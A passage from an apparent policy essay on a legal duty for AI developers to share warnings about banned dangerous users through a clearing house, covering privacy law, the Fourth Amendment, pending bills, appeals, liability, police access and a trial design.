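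In a 2024 murder case, a California appeals court read the Act much more narrowly, holding that Meta and Snap fall outside it because they can use customers' information for their own business. The same reasoning would seem to exclude a developer that trains models on its users' chats. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the ruling would let companies voluntarily give users' messages to any other corporation, and urged the state's supreme court to overturn it. The ruling is too disputed for a drafter to rely on.

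If the Act does cover chatbots, it treats the parts of a warning differently.

| What developer A wants to send | To developer B | To the government without a court order or similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, payment card, device details | Allowed | Only with consent or in an emergency, with few other exceptions |
| Text of the conversation | Forbidden unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent | Only in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, with few other exceptions |
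| "Asked for help sabotaging water pumps" | Probably forbidden, because it reveals what the conversation was about | Probably the same as the text |

A could therefore probably tell B whom it had banned but not why, so B couldn't assess the accusation. One exception lets a company disclose contents to protect its own rights or property. That might cover a warning about a reseller that defrauds A, but it much less clearly covers a warning that protects only a town. The statute should expressly permit companies to share a short reason, as the 2015 cybersecurity law permits them to share technical indicators. The Schiff–Banks bill wouldn't solve this, because it changes only antitrust law.

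### Searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts can also apply it to a company's search if the government is sufficiently involved. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways, partly because federal rules encouraged the tests. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated the national clearing house for child abuse reports as a government body or agent. The clearing house had opened an email and attachments that nobody at AOL had looked at, which the court considered a search.

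An AI clearing house with statutory powers could face the same problem, even if it were formally a private charity. The duty should therefore cover only what developers find in searches they chose to run, and the clearing house should read only passages that someone at the developer has already read.

A developer that searches less will have less to share. But if a court decided that developers had searched on the government's behalf without warrants, prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence in exactly the cases the law was meant to catch.

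### Promises to customers

Developers' contracts with customers often guarantee confidentiality except where the law requires disclosure. A legal duty to share logs fits such contracts better than legal permission, because customers could still sue a developer that was only permitted to share.

Business customers need separate rules because, under the GDPR, a developer usually handles their data on their instructions. If a customer's employee seems to be planning an attack, A should normally contact the customer's security staff first. If the customer itself is the suspect, A should report directly to the clearing house.

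Companies could also argue that the government had taken their property. In a 1984 case about the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect. A law that made OpenAI give rivals millions of ChatGPT's answers would invite such a claim, but a law that only required sharing a saboteur's email address probably wouldn't.

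### Six options for one saboteur

The six main options differ most in how many people they expose. Suppose again that A has 100 million customers. Its detector correctly flags 90 offenders and wrongly flags about 100,000 other people. Reviewers then confirm the 90 and also ban five innocent customers. The saboteur is among the 90 and uses the same email address at B and C, where the requests look ordinary.

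| Option | Who learns what | How soon | Innocent customers of A exposed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all logs | B and C receive every conversation | A week or more, on Google's schedule | About 100 million | The saboteur, if B and C can't find the right conversation |
| Share flagged conversations | B and C receive everything A's detector flags | Minutes or hours | About 100,000 | Offenders whom A's detector doesn't flag |
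| Share indicators of serious threats | B, C and every other member receive the email address and a reason | Within a day of the ban | 5 | Accounts opened with new details |
| Report to a clearing house | The clearing house learns of the ban and tells only B and C | One or two days | 5 | Accounts opened with new details |
| Answer common queries locally | The clearing house learns that 212 of B's users asked for a pump-controller program | Days | None | The saboteur, who is one of the 212 |
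| Protect voluntary sharing | B and C learn whatever A decides to tell them | Whenever A chooses | Depends on what A sends | Anything A keeps to itself |

B already has the saboteur's request for a controller program, so a short warning is enough. Full logs would bury the same information among the conversations of 100 million other people.

Sharing flagged conversations is the fastest option, which could matter if an attack were hours away. But B's staff would have to read about 1,100 conversations for each offender, which would use up much of the time saved. A can be nearly as fast by reviewing apparent threats to life first.

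The table understates the advantage of a clearing house over direct warnings. With six members, A would send the names of its five wrongly banned customers to five companies, making 25 wrongful disclosures. If each of these customers has an account with one other member, a clearing house using private matching would make only five. But the members would have to pay for another organisation and trust it with every ban. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring funded by industry can be poor without the right incentives, so a fixed levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

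A legislature can combine these options. It could require developers to report confirmed bans to the clearing house, and use common queries to measure how far a new jailbreak has spread. It could also protect the informal advice between engineers that no law can compel. The duty would then guarantee a minimum of sharing without making all other contact between developers legally risky.

### Reports to governments

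Incident-reporting laws would do little about the saboteur, although they resemble a sharing duty. They mainly cover model failures or harm that has already happened, whereas A has refused a request and closed an account.

| Law or bill | Deadline | Would A have to report the saboteur? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | No, because the plan alone isn't a reportable incident |
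| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Probably not before serious harm, such as a long failure of the water supply |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours | Probably not, because no catastrophe has happened |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Seven days | Probably not, because it concerns dangerous model behaviour and security failures |

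The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere. If B's controller program relied on a published manual, the bill might not cover B's help even after a disaster.

Reports to the government are still useful for finding out why safeguards failed. To help other developers, the agency that receives them would need the power and staff to send warnings quickly. PYMNTS reported that the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. A bill could set a similar deadline for warning companies.

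### What pending US bills would do

The Schiff–Banks bill would permit exchanges between developers but not require them. Google supports the bill, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026). The U.S. Senate text also protects agreements to delay or limit AI models if the companies notify the Justice Department first, but it doesn't protect boycotts. Even when companies share for security reasons, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk.

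Under other proposals, information would go mainly to the government. The FRONTIER Act would have incident reports sent to a new Commerce Department official, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An earlier draft law, the Great American AI Act, would have sent accident reports to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to that draft's "data-sharing requirements", but the provisions the article describes concern reports and audits. A 2025 bill went further and would have required developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request for government evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

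In October, Johnson reported on a bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on distillation. The bill would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. That could produce common formats for indicators, which any later duty to share would need.

None of these proposals is settled law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A sharing clause could still appear in a later version, so a drafter should check the current text as well as the sponsors' summaries.

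### Access for researchers

Researchers need different data than safety teams do when they look for offenders. Nicholas notes that people who donate their chats may not be typical users, because donating takes interest and some technical skill. Offenders are especially unlikely to volunteer, so donated chats can show how students use a model for homework but not how often offenders move between developers.

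To answer that question, companies could run researchers' queries on their own logs and return totals. Nicholas suggests letting companies test such methods without legal repercussions. A sharing law could allow these tests for a fixed period if a privacy regulator approved each project and researchers never received the identifiers in warnings. Independent researchers should also evaluate the exchange itself, since its members have reasons to present it as a success.

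### Who must share, and about what

A duty should apply to the company that runs the service and controls its logs, even if another company built the model, as when a cloud provider offers an open-weight model to the public. The thresholds in AI safety bills don't fit this purpose well. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Its rules for "large" developers also require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the law might miss a company that learned to train dangerous models more cheaply.

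The number of users is a better basis for a duty about users. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, but that threshold is too high here because a small service can help with a serious attack. A trial could begin with services that have at least a million monthly users, plus smaller ones whose models can give substantial help with biological or cyber weapons. Other small services could receive warnings if they met the security rules.

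Some proposals would give information only to companies that contribute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for reports about risks, incidents and safeguards, to reward participation and prevent free-riding. It recommends sharing commercially sensitive details of training only with governments. Limiting access to contributors makes sense for research findings. For warnings about dangerous people, it would mainly harm the public, because a saboteur could go to a company that doesn't contribute and so hasn't received the warning.

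The list of harms should be short and cover plans as well as completed attacks. The weapons and infrastructure risks in the Schiff–Banks bill are a good starting point and would cover the pumps. A drafter should leave distillation to voluntary exchange because developers already have a commercial reason to cooperate on it. The drafter could add ordinary fraud later if the trial goes well, but should leave out political speech altogether.

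The central sentence of the law could read:

> This duty applies when a provider closes an account after a staff member has read the relevant conversations, and the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the user was trying to cause a listed harm. Within 24 hours, the provider must send the clearing house the account's identifiers and a reason of no more than 50 words.

The words "after a member of its staff has read" mean that an automated flag alone does not trigger the duty. "Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard, but requiring proof would delay warnings until they were useless. The 50-word limit stops A from pasting the whole conversation, although A would still have to remove other people's names.

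### Deadlines and deletion

Twenty-four hours is reasonable because the period starts only after A finishes its review. The recipient should then have 24 hours to look at a matching account if the warning concerns a threat to life, and three working days otherwise. A could correct or add to a warning later.

Identifiers go out of date at different speeds. A home IP address may belong to another customer within weeks, and American phone companies can reassign a disconnected number after 45 days. The clearing house should delete IP addresses after 30 days and phone numbers after 45, unless A confirms they are still in use. It could keep email addresses for a year.

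If B finds no matching account, it shouldn't keep anything. If it finds one but sees no misuse, it should delete the warning after 90 days. A should store the passages it keeps for appeals separately from its training data and let only appeals staff see them.

### People flagged by mistake

Suppose A bans a virologist who was planning legitimate vaccine research and sends B a warning, so B reviews her account too. She needs to know that A sent the warning, what it said and how to challenge it. Otherwise she might persuade A to restore her account without knowing that B still suspects her.

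American credit-reporting law is a useful precedent. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied it. The person can then dispute the information, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. An AI law should set a shorter deadline, because the virologist may need the model for her work. Fourteen days would be reasonable, and an independent reviewer should consider the case if A refuses to change its decision.

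A should notify a banned user when it sends the warning, unless this would endanger someone or damage an investigation. In those cases, it could delay notice for 30 days, and longer only with a judge's approval. Telling the saboteur encourages them to change email addresses, but they already know that A has closed the account, so the notice reveals less than it may seem to.

When A withdraws a warning, the clearing house should tell every recipient within a day. B should then reconsider anything it did because of the warning. B should base any decision to close an account on its own logs, though it could block a dangerous request while someone reviews it.

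### Liability

Penalties need to discourage both failure to report and careless accusations. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a company that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A 30-day delay could therefore cost up to $60 million. If a sharing law copied this without penalising wrong reports, developers would report almost anything suspicious, as banks do.

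A better rule would fine a company for repeatedly withholding confirmed bans or repeatedly sending warnings without proper review. A company that followed the procedure shouldn't be fined for an honest mistake. One that knowingly sends a false warning, or uses one to win a rival's customers, should lose its legal protection and pay anyone it harms.

The law should also protect B from lawsuits over its decision if it reviewed the account on time and recorded its reasons. But the regulator should be able to fine B if it never reviews the warnings it receives.

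### Access by the police

A clearing house would interest investigators as well as criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a warrant that federal investigators obtained in September 2025 for a ChatGPT user they couldn't identify. They specified the account by two of the suspect's prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. If a clearing house stored conversations from six developers, police could search most of the market with one such warrant.

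Constitutional protection for chats is growing but remains unsettled. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that the decision casts serious doubt on the older rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. Chats aren't location records, though, and Best Lawyers considers a 2010 appeals court decision on emails more directly relevant because it required a warrant for messages held by a provider.

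Company policies also differ. OpenAI gives police the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and other court orders, as Pfefferkorn points out. A sharing law should require police to get a warrant for any conversation or reason held by the clearing house. It should also forbid searches for everyone who typed a particular phrase. It could make an exception for immediate danger to life, with a judge reviewing the disclosure afterwards.

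Storing very little would be safer still. Google moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, so it no longer had the database that police had been searching. A clearing house would get much of the same protection if it held only short reasons and encrypted identifiers and left the conversations themselves with the developers.

A's decision to call the police should stay separate from the clearing house. If A thinks the saboteur is about to act, it should tell the police directly and not wait. OpenAI already sends apparent threats to life for human review, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

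### Gaps that no duty closes

Nobody can share the log of an open-weight model that a person runs at home. A law can cover companies that host such models for others, but the saboteur could avoid those companies by buying a computer powerful enough to run the model.

The duty could still partly cover services with zero-retention contracts. If the contract permits, a filter can check each request as it arrives and keep a brief safety record without storing the conversation. The developer could then report that it had blocked a dangerous request, but it would have little evidence if the user appealed, and it couldn't search for the user's earlier requests. The law could require these services to keep only the passages that led to a ban for a serious threat, though some customers would still object.

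A country can require any foreign developer that serves its residents to join the exchange, but it may struggle to fine one without offices or assets there. It could make agreements with allies whose privacy and security rules are similar.

Offenders can also return under new names, as the operator of the biology platform did within days. Developers could ask for identity documents before allowing access to the most dangerous capabilities. That would make returning harder, but it would exclude some legitimate researchers and create another collection of sensitive records. For ordinary chatbot use, the loss of privacy would be far too great.

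### Running a trial

The law could begin as a two-year trial for the largest services and expire unless the legislature renews it. If it expires, the duty to send new warnings should end, but warnings already sent should keep their legal protection. Before the trial starts, members should record how many offenders they catch, how long they keep logs and how many people work on investigations, so that it's possible to tell what changed.

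The most important number is how many offenders members found only because of a warning. When a member receives a warning, it should record whether its own systems had already flagged the account. Suppose six members send 1,000 warnings in a year and 300 match an account elsewhere. The recipients confirm misuse in 120 of these accounts but had already flagged 80 of them, so the exchange produced 40 new detections. If it cost each member $2 million, the total would be $12 million, or $300,000 per new detection. That would be a low price for stopping an attack on a water supply but far too high for stopping a spam campaign.

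Staff would also have reviewed 180 matching accounts without confirming any misuse, or 4.5 for each new detection. Some of the account holders may have committed misuse at the first company but not at the second. Others will be innocent, and evaluators should try to find out how many.

Serious cases will probably be too rare to show whether the exchange works. Even an exchange that would catch one a year on average has a 14% chance of catching none in two years. Randomly withholding some warnings would give clearer evidence but would be hard to defend if lives were at risk. Members could instead agree to let an outside team open test accounts. Some testers would behave like the saboteur and move from A to B and C, while others would ask questions that engineers and virologists legitimately ask. The results would show both missed threats and false accusations without exposing real users.

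| Measure | How to check it | Result that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| New detections | Misuse that the recipient hadn't already flagged, plus the results for test accounts | No serious real case in two years, and members find fewer than a quarter of the test saboteurs |
| False flags | Independent reviewers read a random sample of bans that led to warnings | More than one warning in ten is wrong, and better training doesn't reduce the rate |
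| Speed of warnings | Time from A's ban to B's decision | Half take longer than three days, even after members improve their procedures |
| Time to fix jailbreaks | Time from the first report until the attack and simple variations fail | No improvement on the period before the trial |
| Breaches | Leaks, and any use for another purpose | A leak of users' conversations, or deliberate commercial use that the rules failed to prevent |
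| Side effects | Members' own detections, staffing and log retention | Members lose more detections of their own than the exchange adds |

These limits are starting points, and a legislature may reasonably choose others. It should set them before the trial, because afterwards either side will be able to find a case that supports its view, such as a success or an unfair ban. The sample also has to be large enough, since if reviewers find ten mistakes in 100 warnings, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. If there are only a few hundred warnings or fewer, reviewers should check them all.

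The exchange should be suspended immediately after a serious leak, even if the two years aren't over. The other problems can usually wait for the regular reviews, when the regulator could remove one kind of harm from the list and keep the rest. For example, if warnings about biological weapons prove accurate but most warnings about cyberattacks turn out to concern security testers, the regulator should remove only cyberattacks.
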